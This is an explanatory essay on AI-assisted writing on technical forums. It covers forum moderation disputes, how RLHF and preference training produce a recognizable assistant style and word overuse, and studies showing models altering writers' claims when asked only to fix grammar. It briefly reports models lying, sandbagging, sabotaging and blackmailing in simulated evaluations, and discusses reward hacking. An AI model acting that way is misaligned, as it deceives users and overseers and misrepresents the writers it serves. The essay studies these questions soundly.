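# AI-Generated Writing in Technical Communities: Misalignment, Cultural Erosion or a Question of Quality

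## Kinds of AI-assisted writing and the competing descriptions of the problem

AI-assisted writing is text that a person produces with help from a large language model (LLM), a system trained to predict text and then trained further to act as an assistant. People increasingly use LLMs to draft or rewrite their posts on public technical forums such as LessWrong (reasoning and artificial intelligence), the EA Forum (effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), Hacker News (technology news and discussion) and Stack Exchange (questions and answers, many of them technical). Forum members disagree about whether this is a problem and, if it is, what kind.

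One LessWrong member drafted a post about drone warfare by hand, with the facts and overall structure in place, then had a model turn it into flowing prose. They published the result under their own name as *NATO is dangerously unaware that its military edge is slipping*. The post contrasts a $1,000 drone with a $7 million Abrams tank and warns that Western armies are buying the wrong things. Several readers disputed its claims, including one who replied that drones seem to favour defenders and that NATO is a defensive alliance.

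A moderator made a different complaint in the comments under the post, which LessWrong also lists as *NATO is dangerously unaware of its military vulnerability*. The moderator called the post useful but asked the author to put text this close to model output in a labelled, expandable section, and added that LessWrong would have rejected the same post from a new user. The author answered that writing coherent prose takes them a lot of time, and that they did not see how typical AI phrasing "lowers the object-level quality".

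### The range of assistance

The drone post falls somewhere in the middle of a wide range. Suppose a programmer has noticed a software fault and wants to tell a forum about it. Their rough note reads: "i think the cache bug is from the retry loop, not sure tho, seen it twice". A model could help in any of these ways:

| Form of assistance | What the person supplies | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
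| Transcription of dictation | A spoken account of the fault | Writes it down and drops the "um"s and false starts |
| Proofreading | The typed note | Fixes spelling and capitals: "I think the cache bug is from the retry loop. Not sure, though. Seen it twice." |
| Light editing | A full draft | Changes scattered words or sentences, such as "is from" to "comes from" |
| Heavy editing | A full draft | Rewrites several sentences in a row or adds paragraphs: "The cache bug originates in the retry loop, a pattern observed repeatedly." |
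| Drafting from an outline | Bullet points: the fault, the suspected cause, two sightings | Writes a five-paragraph post with an introduction and a recommended fix |
| Full generation | "Write a post about cache bugs in retry loops" | Supplies the claims as well as the words |
| Posting by an autonomous agent | An account and a standing instruction | Picks a topic, writes and posts, with nobody reading the text first |

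Real workflows are hard to place in one row. Neel Nanda, who researches how the insides of language models work, dictates a verbatim rough draft, gives the audio to Google's Gemini with samples of his past writing and instructions to keep his voice, then edits the output. He described this in the comments on *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, the post announcing LessWrong's new rules, and said he had used substantial AI assistance on several of his widely read posts. Another commenter who dictates said that the model mostly removes stutters. A third also has it fix clumsy wording, changes of mind and additions that belong in an earlier section. All three dictate their posts, but they differ in how much of the published wording they spoke.

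LessWrong's moderators draw the line between light and heavy editing. Editing is light when a model makes line edits and suggests changes to a fairly small number of separate sentences, and heavy when it rewrites several sentences in a row or adds paragraphs. The moderators acknowledge that the line isn't sharp. Their footnote on what counts as "substantially" edited text reads "We'll know it when we see it." Some writers avoid the question by asking a model for suggestions and making every change themselves.

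The table sorts texts by who produced the wording, which is what *origin* means in these disputes, and shows little about who did the thinking. Someone can take a whole argument from a model and put it in their own words without using any of the kinds of help listed in the table. LessWrong counts such a text as human, provided the writer doesn't borrow whole phrases. One commenter on the announcement objected that they care far more about whether the facts and arguments came from a model than whether the words did.

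*We need to be able to talk about AI use* offers another way to grade assistance, with five levels: text that no AI has touched, text written with AI as a tool, with AI as a collaborator, or with AI as the primary drafter, and text that a model generates from a short prompt. Its author admits that the levels blur, because a very detailed prompt at the fifth level can involve more creative control than a hasty edit at the fourth.

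*Where AI assistance ends and the writer begins* (2026) judges AI assistance by whose experience is on the page, whose position the piece takes and whose voice carries it, rather than by amount. A spell-checker touches every word and takes nothing from the writer, while a model that answers the question of what the writer thinks may touch almost no words and take "the only thing that mattered". In the drone case, the author could fairly claim the position, and the argument would be about the voice. Even that argument depends on how voice is defined. If it belongs to whoever first put those words in that order, a human copy editor who rewrites a paragraph also takes it away from the writer.

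At the far end of the range, people don't always know whether a person was involved. In *Wholly AI generated posts should not be allowed on the EA Forum*, a forum member complained that bots seemed to be signing up and posting by themselves. Another member didn't know which posts this meant and asked for examples. An agent (a program that uses a model to take actions, such as editing a web page) can also work openly. LessWrong's new editor lets an author invite one into a draft, and Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a labelled block in the announcement explaining the feature.

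### Why prose matters in a technical community

A public technical community, in the sense that matters here, is a site where anyone can read discussions of technical subjects, most people can join in, and members help decide through votes and replies what deserves attention. Most contributors are strangers to most readers. A reader who has never heard of the author has the text to go on and not much else, so they use the prose to judge the thinking. One commenter in *Policy for LLM writing on LessWrong* wants writers to produce their own words so that readers can see the mental models behind them, ask follow-up questions and hold the writer to the answers. (The argument that AI text is not testimony starts from the same wish.)

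Communities also have to check what strangers submit, and much of this work falls to volunteers, including readers who spot mistakes, experts who answer for free, and moderators. Raemon, a LessWrong moderator, worries in the same discussion that models let large numbers of people submit material without really checking whether it is true and relevant. Writing a decent post used to take some effort, which acted as a crude filter. A commenter on LessWrong's announcement compared this to *proof-of-work*, a computing term for a task that someone must use resources to complete before others will accept their request. The comparison has a weakness, because effort also filters out people with good ideas who write slowly or in a second language.

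Another concern is the archive, because people search forum threads years after the conversation ended and developers train new models on text from the web. *The social contract of writing* treats everything written after 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, as affected to some degree by language models. It compares earlier writing to steel made before nuclear testing, which was prized because it carried no fallout. The essay also predicts that demand for original writing will grow, both among readers and among companies that need it to train models.

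Text that people post about models can also influence later models. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that surfaced in Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and this text entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. Kulveit and colleagues consider the actual harm small.

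### Alignment and misalignment

*Alignment* is the degree to which an AI system behaves in line with what people intend, value or accept as norms, and *misalignment* is a departure from these. People usually associate misalignment with more alarming behaviour than how a model writes. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introduction from a Washington think tank, lists models that lied, hid their capabilities, sabotaged tasks and blackmailed people in simulated scenarios. Many of those cases come from experiments that researchers designed to provoke such behaviour. A model that makes everyone's posts sound alike is a much milder case, and some people will think it a stretch to call it misalignment.

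Whether it is a stretch to call this misalignment depends partly on whose intentions count. The definition could refer to the intentions of the developer, the user, a particular community or society as a whole, and these can differ. A model that turns rough notes into smooth, confident prose may do exactly what its developer trained it to do and what its user asked for, and still fill a forum with text that the other members don't want.

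### Four claims that people run together

People arguing on forums tend to shift between four claims. A person can accept any one and doubt the others, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

**Narrow misalignment** is the claim that a model writes in ways that neither its developers nor its users intended, because of something in its training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an unusually clear case. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures increasingly often in their metaphors. Investigators traced the pattern to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, in which a reward signal (a score that training uses to make some answers more likely) had unintentionally favoured answers containing creature words. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin",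 but the pattern also spread to responses where users had not selected it.

To make the same case about a more familiar trait, such as a stock phrase or a fondness for tidy summaries, researchers would have to show that the trait exists, find the training step that produced it, and establish that developers and users didn't want it. I expect the last part to be the hardest.

 If developers trained for polish and users ask for polish, then a polished style is aligned in the narrow sense, however tired of it readers become. (AI researchers also use "narrow misalignment" for something else. In OpenAI's *Emergent misalignment* it means bad behaviour in one specific area, such as writing insecure code, which can lead to bad behaviour elsewhere.)

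**Aggregate misalignment** is the claim that each writer is content with the help they got, but their combined choices push the community into a state its members don't want. This can hold even if nothing goes wrong inside any model. The moderator in the drone case made a similar argument, saying that the post itself was useful but that "everyone pasting content like this" would be a "much worse attractor", meaning a worse state for the site to settle into.

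Kulveit and colleagues apply the word "alignment" to economies, cultures and states as well as to AI systems. They use it to mean how far a system satisfies what humans want, individually or collectively. They argue that culture has stayed roughly aligned because it needed people to create it and pass it on, and that AI could weaken that dependence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) adds an intermediate step, in which people working with AI assistants outcompete people working alone. If the values in the assisted work differ systematically from those in unassisted work, culturally important work could drift away from human values before any AI acts on its own. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) cites a precedent from economic theory, Kleinberg and Raghavan's result that relying on the same algorithmic advice can benefit each person and still lower social welfare.

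Defenders of the aggregate claim need evidence that the individual users were satisfied, that members reject the overall result, and that the individual uses caused it. A large number of AI-written posts would not be enough. The claim would be weakened if a few careless posters did most of the damage, or if members liked the forum better than before. It is also unclear what the word "misalignment" adds, since people can damage a shared resource without AI, as when herders overgraze a common pasture. The word would be more useful if the models' shared habits push many writers in the same direction.

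**Cultural erosion.** On this view, a community gradually loses variety, trust or skill, whether or not any AI system in it is misaligned. One LessWrong moderator, who partly disagreed with colleagues, worried about AI content "corroding LW culture". The moderator argued that people who post something implicitly vouch that each statement in it is interesting and belongs in the conversation. In *LLM text makes human interactions less fun*, a developer writes that they would rather read broken English than something that sounds like AI, because it at least comes from a person.

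Researchers make related claims about society at large. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) argues that models favour common patterns of language and ideas, and their outputs begin to shape how users express themselves. *Memetic Capture* (2026) focuses more on AI replacing the people with whom others form and contest their values. Researchers could test either idea on a small scale using a forum's dated records.

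Unlike aggregate misalignment, erosion can happen without members objecting to it. They may not notice it, or may think it worthwhile because more people can take part. The useful evidence is therefore about change over time in how much texts by different people differ, whether members trust what they read, and whether they can still write and argue without help. Comparisons with communities that use little AI would also matter, since forums change for reasons unrelated to language models too.

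**Quality.** On this view, a text is a problem only if it is bad, whoever or whatever wrote it. Much of the argument is about the word *slop*, an informal term for AI text that someone posts with little care. *LLM Style Slop is Absolutely Everywhere*, which its author calls something of a rant, uses it for AI-sounding prose that people post without being candid about its origin. Others apply it to any careless text. A commenter on LessWrong's announcement granted that humans also produce nonsense, but thought the term "AI-slop" existed because many people overestimate how reliable their models are and so post more confident errors than before.

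Practical considerations also support the quality view. A commenter in *How much of a post are you comfortable for AI to write?* pointed to authors who lack confidence in their English or have little time, and to posts that would never appear without AI. Sometimes the realistic alternative to an AI-written post is a worse one. A commenter replying to *Please do not use AI to write for you* said that many low-effort human posts would have benefited from a discussion with Claude first, but wanted people to rewrite the result in their own words.

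Researchers could test the quality view by giving readers human and AI texts of similar accuracy and clarity, hiding the origin, and asking which ones were worth reading. If readers complain about errors and padding, and stop complaining once someone fixes them, the quality view looks strong. It is harder to defend when a reader enjoys a post, learns that a model wrote it, and feels cheated. Defenders can call that reaction a prejudice, or they can concede that the reader wanted something from the author besides a good text.

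## How training produces a recognizable AI style

When forum readers complain that a post "sounds like AI", they usually mean that it sounds like a chat assistant. The writing is smooth and evenly organized, with more lists than the subject needs and a few overused words. Language models don't start out writing this way. Developers train an assistant in stages, and researchers can compare copies of the same model from different stages to see when the style appears. The claim of narrow misalignment depends on such comparisons.

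### From text prediction to an assistant

Training starts with *pretraining*. A model processes an enormous amount of text, most of it by people, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it predicts each next word a little better. The result is a *base model*, which can imitate many kinds of writing but doesn't reliably answer questions. Given the first half of the programmer's note about the cache bug, it might continue in the same lower-case style or produce an annoyed reply from another forum user.

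*Instruction tuning* comes next. Developers give the model example requests paired with suitable answers and train it to predict the answers. The model learns to answer requests, and it also picks up the layout and tone of the examples.

In *preference training*, people see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. In the best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these choices to train a separate *reward model* that scores answers, then adjust the assistant to produce higher-scoring ones. Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the assistant from the recorded choices without a separate reward model. Some developers then add more reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. *Post-training* means all training after pretraining.

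Most of the recognizable AI style seems to come from post-training. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions by having both continue the same openings from human-written news, essays, fiction, opinion pieces and scientific abstracts. Only continuations about as long as the human original were kept. Pangram, a program that estimates whether a text is machine-written, flagged 98.5% of the continuations from post-trained models and 9.2% of those from base models. Because a detector may simply be better at detecting assistant prose than other machine text, the paper also measured how much of each continuation matched, word for word, a large collection of public text from before 2023. The post-trained models' text matched least in all five genres.

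*Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu et al., 2026) compares training stages by having four versions of one open model, OLMo 32B, continue the same short stories. One of its measures is how unevenly a story moves between topics. A human author may stay with one topic for several sentences and then jump to another. On stories from *The New Yorker*, the base model's continuations were 8.0% less uneven than the human originals, and the instruction-tuned model's were 15.1% less uneven. Unevenness fell further with later training. The difference between the base and instruction-tuned models may partly reflect prompting, because only the tuned model received its story inside a chat-style instruction. Still, preference training seems to add to a flattening that began earlier.

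### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Preference training deserves special attention because it can turn a barely noticeable taste into a large change in output. The standard way to describe a rater's choice is the Bradley–Terry model. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, give it in a form equivalent to this:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

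Here $x$ is the request, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two answers to it. The left side is the probability $P$ that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ (the sign $\succ$ means "preferred to"). The reward $r(x,y)$ is a number that measures how good answer $y$ is. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, with $e$ about 2.718, turns any difference $z$ into a probability between 0 and 1. If the two rewards are equal, the probability is 50%, and if the reward for $y_1$ is 0.3 higher, it is about 57%.

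RLHF then looks for a model that earns a high reward without moving too far from where it started. For a single request, the objective is:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - b\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The model in training is $\pi$, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that it gives answer $y$ to request $x$. The starting model, $\pi_0$, is usually the instruction-tuned one. $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the answers that $\pi$ produces. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far $\pi$ has moved from $\pi_0$. It is the average of $\ln\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_0(y \mid x)\big)$ over those same answers. The positive number $b$ sets the strength of the KL penalty, without which the model could drift into strange text that happens to score well.

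The best possible solution is:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/b\big)}{Z(x)}$$

$\pi^*$ is the optimal model, $\exp(r/b)$ is $e$ raised to the power $r/b$, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results so the probabilities add to 1. Training therefore multiplies each answer's starting probability by an amount that grows exponentially with the answer's reward.

Suppose two answers are identical except that one says "delve into" where the other says "look at", and the "delve" answer's reward is higher by $r = 0.3$. With $b = 0.1$, training multiplies the word's starting probability by $\exp(0.3/0.1) = e^3$, or about 20, so a model that used "delve" once in 10,000 opportunities would now use it about 20 times. Yet raters choosing between the two answers would pick the one with "delve" only 57 times in 100. The table shows how the growth of a rare word depends on $r$ and $b$.

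| Raters who choose the version with the word | Reward advantage $r$ | Growth with $b = 0.2$ | Growth with $b = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | none | none |
| 52.4% | 0.10 | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 54.4% | 0.18 | 2.4 times | 5.8 times |
| 57.4% | 0.30 | 4.5 times | 20 times |

The formula simplifies real training. Raters judge whole answers, the reward model only estimates their preferences, and training stops short of the optimum. A word that improves an answer the first time may also hurt it the third time. The formula shows that a mild preference could produce heavy overuse, but it takes experiments to find out whether that happened with any particular word.

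### Experiments on word overuse

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, first looked for words that become more common in post-training. They took 9,853 biomedical abstracts from 2020, before ChatGPT existed, and had the base and post-trained versions of a small Llama model from Meta continue the first half of each. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base model's text and 51.4 times in the post-trained model's. "Underscore" went from 4.3 to 124.9. The post-trained model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and 813 of those were also more common in its text than in the real second halves. A few of the words reflect the sample, such as "radar", which made the top 20 because several abstracts were about radar.

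Juzek and Ward then tested whether raters like such words. The post-trained Llama wrote 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts from keyword summaries. The researchers threw out versions containing any of 21 notorious AI words, since raters might recognize them, and picked 30 pairs of versions similar in length, one with many words from the Llama list and one with few. AI companies often hire raters in the Global South, so the researchers recruited 400 people from countries in that region where English is official or widely used. They excluded nearly half for careless or incomplete work, which left 4,039 ratings. Raters preferred the version with more of the words 52.4% of the time.

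That preference is small, and the evidence for it is weaker than the main test's $p < 0.01$ suggests. The test treats every rating as independent, although each person rated up to 20 pairs. A second analysis accounts for differences between people and pairs and also estimates 52.4%, but it tests that figure against zero instead of the 50% expected by chance. The estimate is only about 1.5 standard errors from 50%, which is too close to rule out chance by the usual standard.

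The raters also seemed to dislike some of the most overused words. In pairs where the word-heavy version contained "nuanced", they chose that version only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Florida State University's *Why Does ChatGPT 'Delve' So Much?* describes a similar result from Juzek and Ward's previous experiment, in which participants reacted much more negatively to "delve" than to other buzzwords. Perhaps these words had become too conspicuous by the time of the experiments. If so, the results don't show what raters thought of them when developers were collecting choices for the first assistants. In the paper on that earlier work, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward also looked for a cause in model architecture, algorithms and training data, and found no evidence for any of these.

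Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from a preference dataset used to train many open reward models. When only one of the two answers contained jargon, raters chose that answer 54.4% of the time; for list formatting, the figure was 65.5%. By the formula above, with $b = 0.1$, a preference as strong as the one for lists would increase a format's share of answers from 1% to about 86%. Nobody controlled for other differences between the answers, though, and the ones with jargon may also have been better informed.

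Language models already overuse some words before they are trained on raters' preferences. *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts* (Juzek, Ming and Hernandez, 2026) uses 42,000 abstracts and six model families to separate the base model's habits from later ones. To score a word, it takes the post-trained model's rate of use, subtracts the human rate or the base model's rate, whichever is higher, and then subtracts any overuse by the base model. If a word occurs in 10% of human passages, 12% of the base model's and 20% of the post-trained model's, the score is 8 points minus 2, or 6. "Furthermore", "additionally", "highlight" and "crucial" all score high, but base models already overused "suggest" as much as post-trained models did. The method can't distinguish the effects of preference training from those of instruction tuning, because it compares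 only the base model with the finished one.

*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) disputes that post-training makes the style worse. But it compared only four pairs of models, and its test was so weak that a roughly thirteenfold rise in one pair didn't count as significant.

OpenAI's goblin case remains the most direct evidence, because the company could inspect the reward, which favoured the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets it audited. OpenAI also describes a feedback loop in which answers a model produces during training become examples for later fine-tuning. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures even more than its predecessor, so a verbal habit can persist without the feature that started it. However, the reward was meant to encourage playfulness, so the case is weak evidence of what ordinary raters prefer.

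### Why different companies' models sound alike

Assistants from different companies have some tics of their own, as one might expect if each company hires its own raters, but their writing is strikingly similar. The Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters* notes that when writing about diabetes, ChatGPT tended to use "glucose" and Google's Gemini "blood sugar". In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and compared the answers by meaning, on a scale where 1 is identical. Among the 25 models they report on in detail, answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82. Asked to describe a line of phone cases, models from DeepSeek and OpenAI both produced the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

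Those averages exaggerate the problem. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out that the original study compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests, and two answers about the same thing will always look more alike. They found that 20% to 32% of pairs of answers to the same request scored above 0.8 even when the ideas were different. The original pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so part of the effect remains. Neither team collected human answers for comparison, so it is unknown how much of the effect is peculiar to machines. Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the 750 answers involved a river.

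One explanation is that the models learned to prefer the same expressions from similar human text. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) found that answers from a given model were already very similar after instruction tuning, and that preference training added only a little. They then tried to teach a model new metaphors by adding one copy of a food metaphor for each topic to about a thousand training examples, including "Time is a sandwich made in the morning and eaten at noon". Asked for a metaphor about time, the trained model did not adopt the sandwich and chose a river 48% of the time. It adopted the sandwich only when the training examples included five to seven copies. When the added metaphor was already the model's most common choice, one copy was enough to raise its share to between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic.

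This fits the mathematics of preference training, which multiplies existing probabilities. It's also compatible with the experiments on "underscore" and similar words, since a base model can contain a tendency that shows up only after post-training. But pretraining probably isn't the only cause. Li and colleagues cite Hamilton and Mimno, who trace the recurring names and settings in AI stories to preference data, and Zhang and colleagues, whose work suggests that raters systematically favour familiar text. Raters at different companies may therefore push their models in the same direction without coordinating. Jiang and colleagues suggest two further causes, shared data and training on text from other models. Outsiders can't check either while companies keep their training data private.

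### Whether newer models have lost the style

Some of the words best known as signs of AI writing have nearly disappeared. In *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) counted words in every paper since 1982 from the main conference on human-computer interaction. "Delve" rose from 0.07 uses per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024, then fell to 0.06 in 2026. "Underscore" kept rising, from 0.12 to 0.83 to 1.23 over the same years. Of 17 words that earlier researchers had associated with AI, 11 had more than doubled in frequency by 2024, but only 6 were still at double their old level in 2026.

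These papers show what people publish, which is only indirect evidence about models. Developers may have trained models to use "delve" less, or authors may have learned to delete it. Kosch and colleagues cite an earlier finding that use of several such words dropped sharply in early 2024, after people learned that models favoured them.

Meanwhile, other signs have become more common. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) reports that the share of medical preprints (papers posted before peer review) with an em dash in the discussion section roughly tripled after chatbots arrived, reaching 23.5% in the third quarter of 2025. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) hypothesizes that models learn to organize answers with headings and bullet points, and that this habit produces dashes when a user asks for plain prose. Readers now also look for patterns that are harder to count. *LLM Style Slop is Absolutely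 Everywhere* lists "Not X — Y" constructions, sentences that only announce what comes next, and strings of short sentences with a "punchline rhythm". It reports that almost all models still sound extremely similar, and speculates that companies earn more from coding agents than they would from better prose.

A list of words from 2024 is a poor guide to how models write in late 2026, but it is too early to say that the style has gone. Researchers can't easily repeat the base-model comparisons on ChatGPT because OpenAI has not released a base version of its main models since before GPT-4.

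### Whose preferences count

If raters did slightly favour these words, the model did what it was trained to do, and it's hard to say what went wrong. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025), a study of whether AI-associated words are entering speech, observes that "misalignment" becomes ambiguous if the words reflect real human preferences, but not those of the intended users.

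Juzek and Ward make the problem concrete. Raters tend to be young and to live in the Global South, while most of the complaints about "delve" have come from the Global North. Nearly all the overused words were already becoming more common before language models arrived. Raters may just have sped up an ordinary change in English that other readers would have met later anyway. On this view, people who call the result misaligned are treating their own English as the standard and someone else's as a defect. (Some people have guessed that "delve" is more common in the raters' dialects, but follow-up work hasn't confirmed it.)

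Companies use raters' choices as a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in, for what users will find helpful, not to find out what raters enjoy. Juzek and Ward raise the possibility that people who skim an unfamiliar abstract take certain words as a sign of quality. A model that learns to supply those words without the quality scores better on the proxy while becoming less helpful. This is *reward hacking*, a standard kind of alignment failure, and it can happen without anyone's dialect being wrong. A rater also sees a text once, next to one alternative, while a forum reader may be seeing the same phrase for the hundredth time that month. Picking the text with "delve" in a close comparison therefore doesn't mean that the rater wants to see the word twenty times as often.

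Bharadwaj and colleagues provide the best evidence for the reply, because they compared the reward models' preferences with people's. They rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature, such as jargon, while keeping the rest as similar as possible, and had three people judge each of 100 pairs per feature. For jargon and for vagueness, the reward models' preferences differed from the human majority's more than half the time. The judges were not the people who rated the training data, and the exaggerated texts were artificial. Even so, the results make it hard to argue that people asked for a jargon-heavy style. For list formatting, the preferences differed only about 15% of the time, which suggests that many people do like lists.

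Under the narrow definition of misalignment, forum readers' irritation matters only if it means the model failed the person who used it. Someone who asks for help with a post usually wants people to read it, so a model whose style makes readers close the tab has failed that person, even if they were pleased with the draft. If the person doesn't care how readers react, the readers may still have a good complaint, but not one about narrow misalignment.

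The label therefore fits some traits better than others. It fits the goblins, which OpenAI removed once it found the cause, and there is a good case for applying it to unnecessary jargon, but it fits lists badly. Whether it fits "delve" is still unclear. A developer could get some evidence by having raters read an assistant's answers every day for a month and then choose again.

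## What happens to a writer's meaning when a model edits

An edit that changes a writer's claims is more serious than one that only adds a stock phrase, which can annoy readers but leaves the claims intact. The heavy edit of the programmer's note about the cache bug, for example, removed the doubt and replaced two sightings with an unspecified number. If the bug turns out to be somewhere else, the edited note will be wrong, even though the programmer was honest about being unsure.

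*Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, 2026) describes how to spot such changes without knowing the facts, by looking for a situation that the original allows but the edited version rules out. Changing "often" to "always" rules out exceptions, so it changes the claim even if no exception ever turns up. Looking for a situation that only the edited version allows catches claims that an edit has weakened.

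*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) looks for changes in meaning in essays that people wrote with a chatbot available, student essays that models revised, and peer reviews for an AI conference.

### Essays written with a chatbot available

Abdulhai and colleagues paid 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on "Does money lead to happiness?" They randomly chose 45 people to write without AI and gave the other 55 access to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to use however they liked.

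The researchers classed 28 of those 55 people as light users, meaning that the person reported generating less than 40% of the text with the model and the chat log was consistent with this. Twelve people refused to let the model write any of their essay. The main results compare the remaining 27, the heavy users, with the 45 people who had no AI.

GPT-4o classified each essay as for, against or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher, in relative terms, among heavy users than in the group without AI. If 30% of the unaided essays had been neutral, about 51% of the heavy users' essays would have been. Heavy users' essays also contained about half as many pronouns and relied more on statistics and expert opinion.

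Heavy AI users rated their essays as somewhat less creative and much less in their own voice than people who wrote without AI rated theirs. Yet both groups were about equally satisfied with their essays and reported struggling about as much to write them. Light users' answers and essays looked much like those of people who wrote without AI.

Participants were randomly assigned access to the model but chose whether to use it heavily. Someone with no firm view about money and happiness may be more likely to hand the essay over, and might have written a neutral one anyway. Comparing all 55 people in one group with all 45 in the other would avoid this problem, though people who barely used the model would dilute any effect. Abdulhai and colleagues asked participants beforehand about their writing habits and attitudes to AI, but not what they thought about money. They conclude that the AI essays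 failed to convey people's actual opinions, which they can't know without a record of those opinions.

Weak opinions do not explain the loss of voice as easily, since a person who has them can still recognize their own prose. The finding that satisfaction did not change is less certain, because a comparison with only 27 heavy users could easily miss a moderate difference.

### Revisions of 86 student essays

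In the next part, the models received finished drafts, so a writer's choice to delegate could not affect the results. The drafts come from *ArgRewrite V.2* (2022), a collection of essays about self-driving cars that 86 university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT, and then revised after feedback from a writing instructor. *Effective Interfaces for Student-Driven Revision Sessions for Argumentative Writing* (2021) describes the assignment as a newspaper opinion piece that set out both sides and then chose one.

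Abdulhai and colleagues had GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku revise the same drafts, and compared the results with the students' own revisions. They used five kinds of instruction, whose names don't always match what the prompts requested:

| Name | What the prompt asked for | Could a model comply without changing any claim? |
|---|---|---|
| General | Revise the essay | Yes, though the request is vague |
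| Minimal | Rewrite the essay at a similar length | Yes, but it invites new wording throughout |
| Grammar | Revise the essay for grammar | Yes, easily |
| Completion | Finish an essay from its first paragraph | No |
| Expansion | Add detail and depth to the ideas | Hardly |

One grammar edit of two sentences changed a student's argument about self-driving cars. The student had written that introducing the cars slowly would cause lingering tension, that for now the advantages did not outweigh the drawbacks, and that perhaps America was not ready. Claude Haiku reversed the comparison, so that the drawbacks did not outweigh the advantages. It also removed "perhaps", added that the tension would last until production costs fell, and made America's readiness depend on introducing the cars efficiently. None of these changes corrected the grammar. The student had reasoned from an unfavourable balance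 to a cautious conclusion. In the edited version, the conclusion is firmer, but the comparison no longer supports it.

Other edits were milder. Another student concluded that self-driving cars would be more of a hindrance to society than a help, and kept that sentence word for word when revising. GPT-5 mini's grammar edit limited the claim to "the near term" and added a recommendation that careful testing continue. It also added an argument that AI struggles with weather and sudden obstacles. Readers of this version would still know which side the student was on, but they would think the student's view was more moderate.

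Abdulhai and colleagues looked for a pattern across all the essays using *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a program assigns to texts so that those with similar content get similar lists. They plotted each draft and its revision as two points joined by an arrow. The arrows for the students' revisions were short and pointed in many directions, while those for the models' revisions were generally longer and pointed the same way, towards a part of the plot that contained no human essays. This happened with all three models, even under the grammar instruction.

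The researchers also measured how much the vocabulary changed, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

Here $P$ is each word's share of the draft, $Q$ is its share of the revision, and $M$ is the average of the two. KL is the same divergence that is used to limit how far a model moves during RLHF. The result is 0 when the two texts use the same words in the same proportions, and rises as the proportions diverge. Students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Claude Haiku's general revisions averaged 0.476, and many of GPT-5 mini's scored above 0.7.

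### How well these measures capture meaning

Both measures can miss a change of meaning. "The benefits outweigh the drawbacks" and "the drawbacks outweigh the benefits" contain the same words, so the divergence between them is 0. The measures can also register a change of meaning when there is none, because an embedding may move when a text only becomes longer or more formal. Some of the shift in a common direction could therefore come from the familiar assistant style.

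Abdulhai and colleagues got similar plots from a second embedding program, but that program could share these weaknesses. They also rely on selected examples to argue that the models steered essays towards support for self-driving cars. The student essay that called the cars a hindrance is a counterexample, because all five of GPT-5 mini's versions still opposed them.

The prompts matter too. "Minimal" edits moved the essays about as far as expansions did (0.225 to 0.312 on one embedding program, compared with 0.199 to 0.383 for expansions), but this is less surprising given that the prompt requested a rewrite. The grammar instruction is a better test, but in the runs behind the headline result the models also received the instructor's feedback. Sample feedback to a student in *ArgRewrite V.2* describes an unclear stance and a missing rebuttal, neither of which can be fixed by correcting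 grammar.

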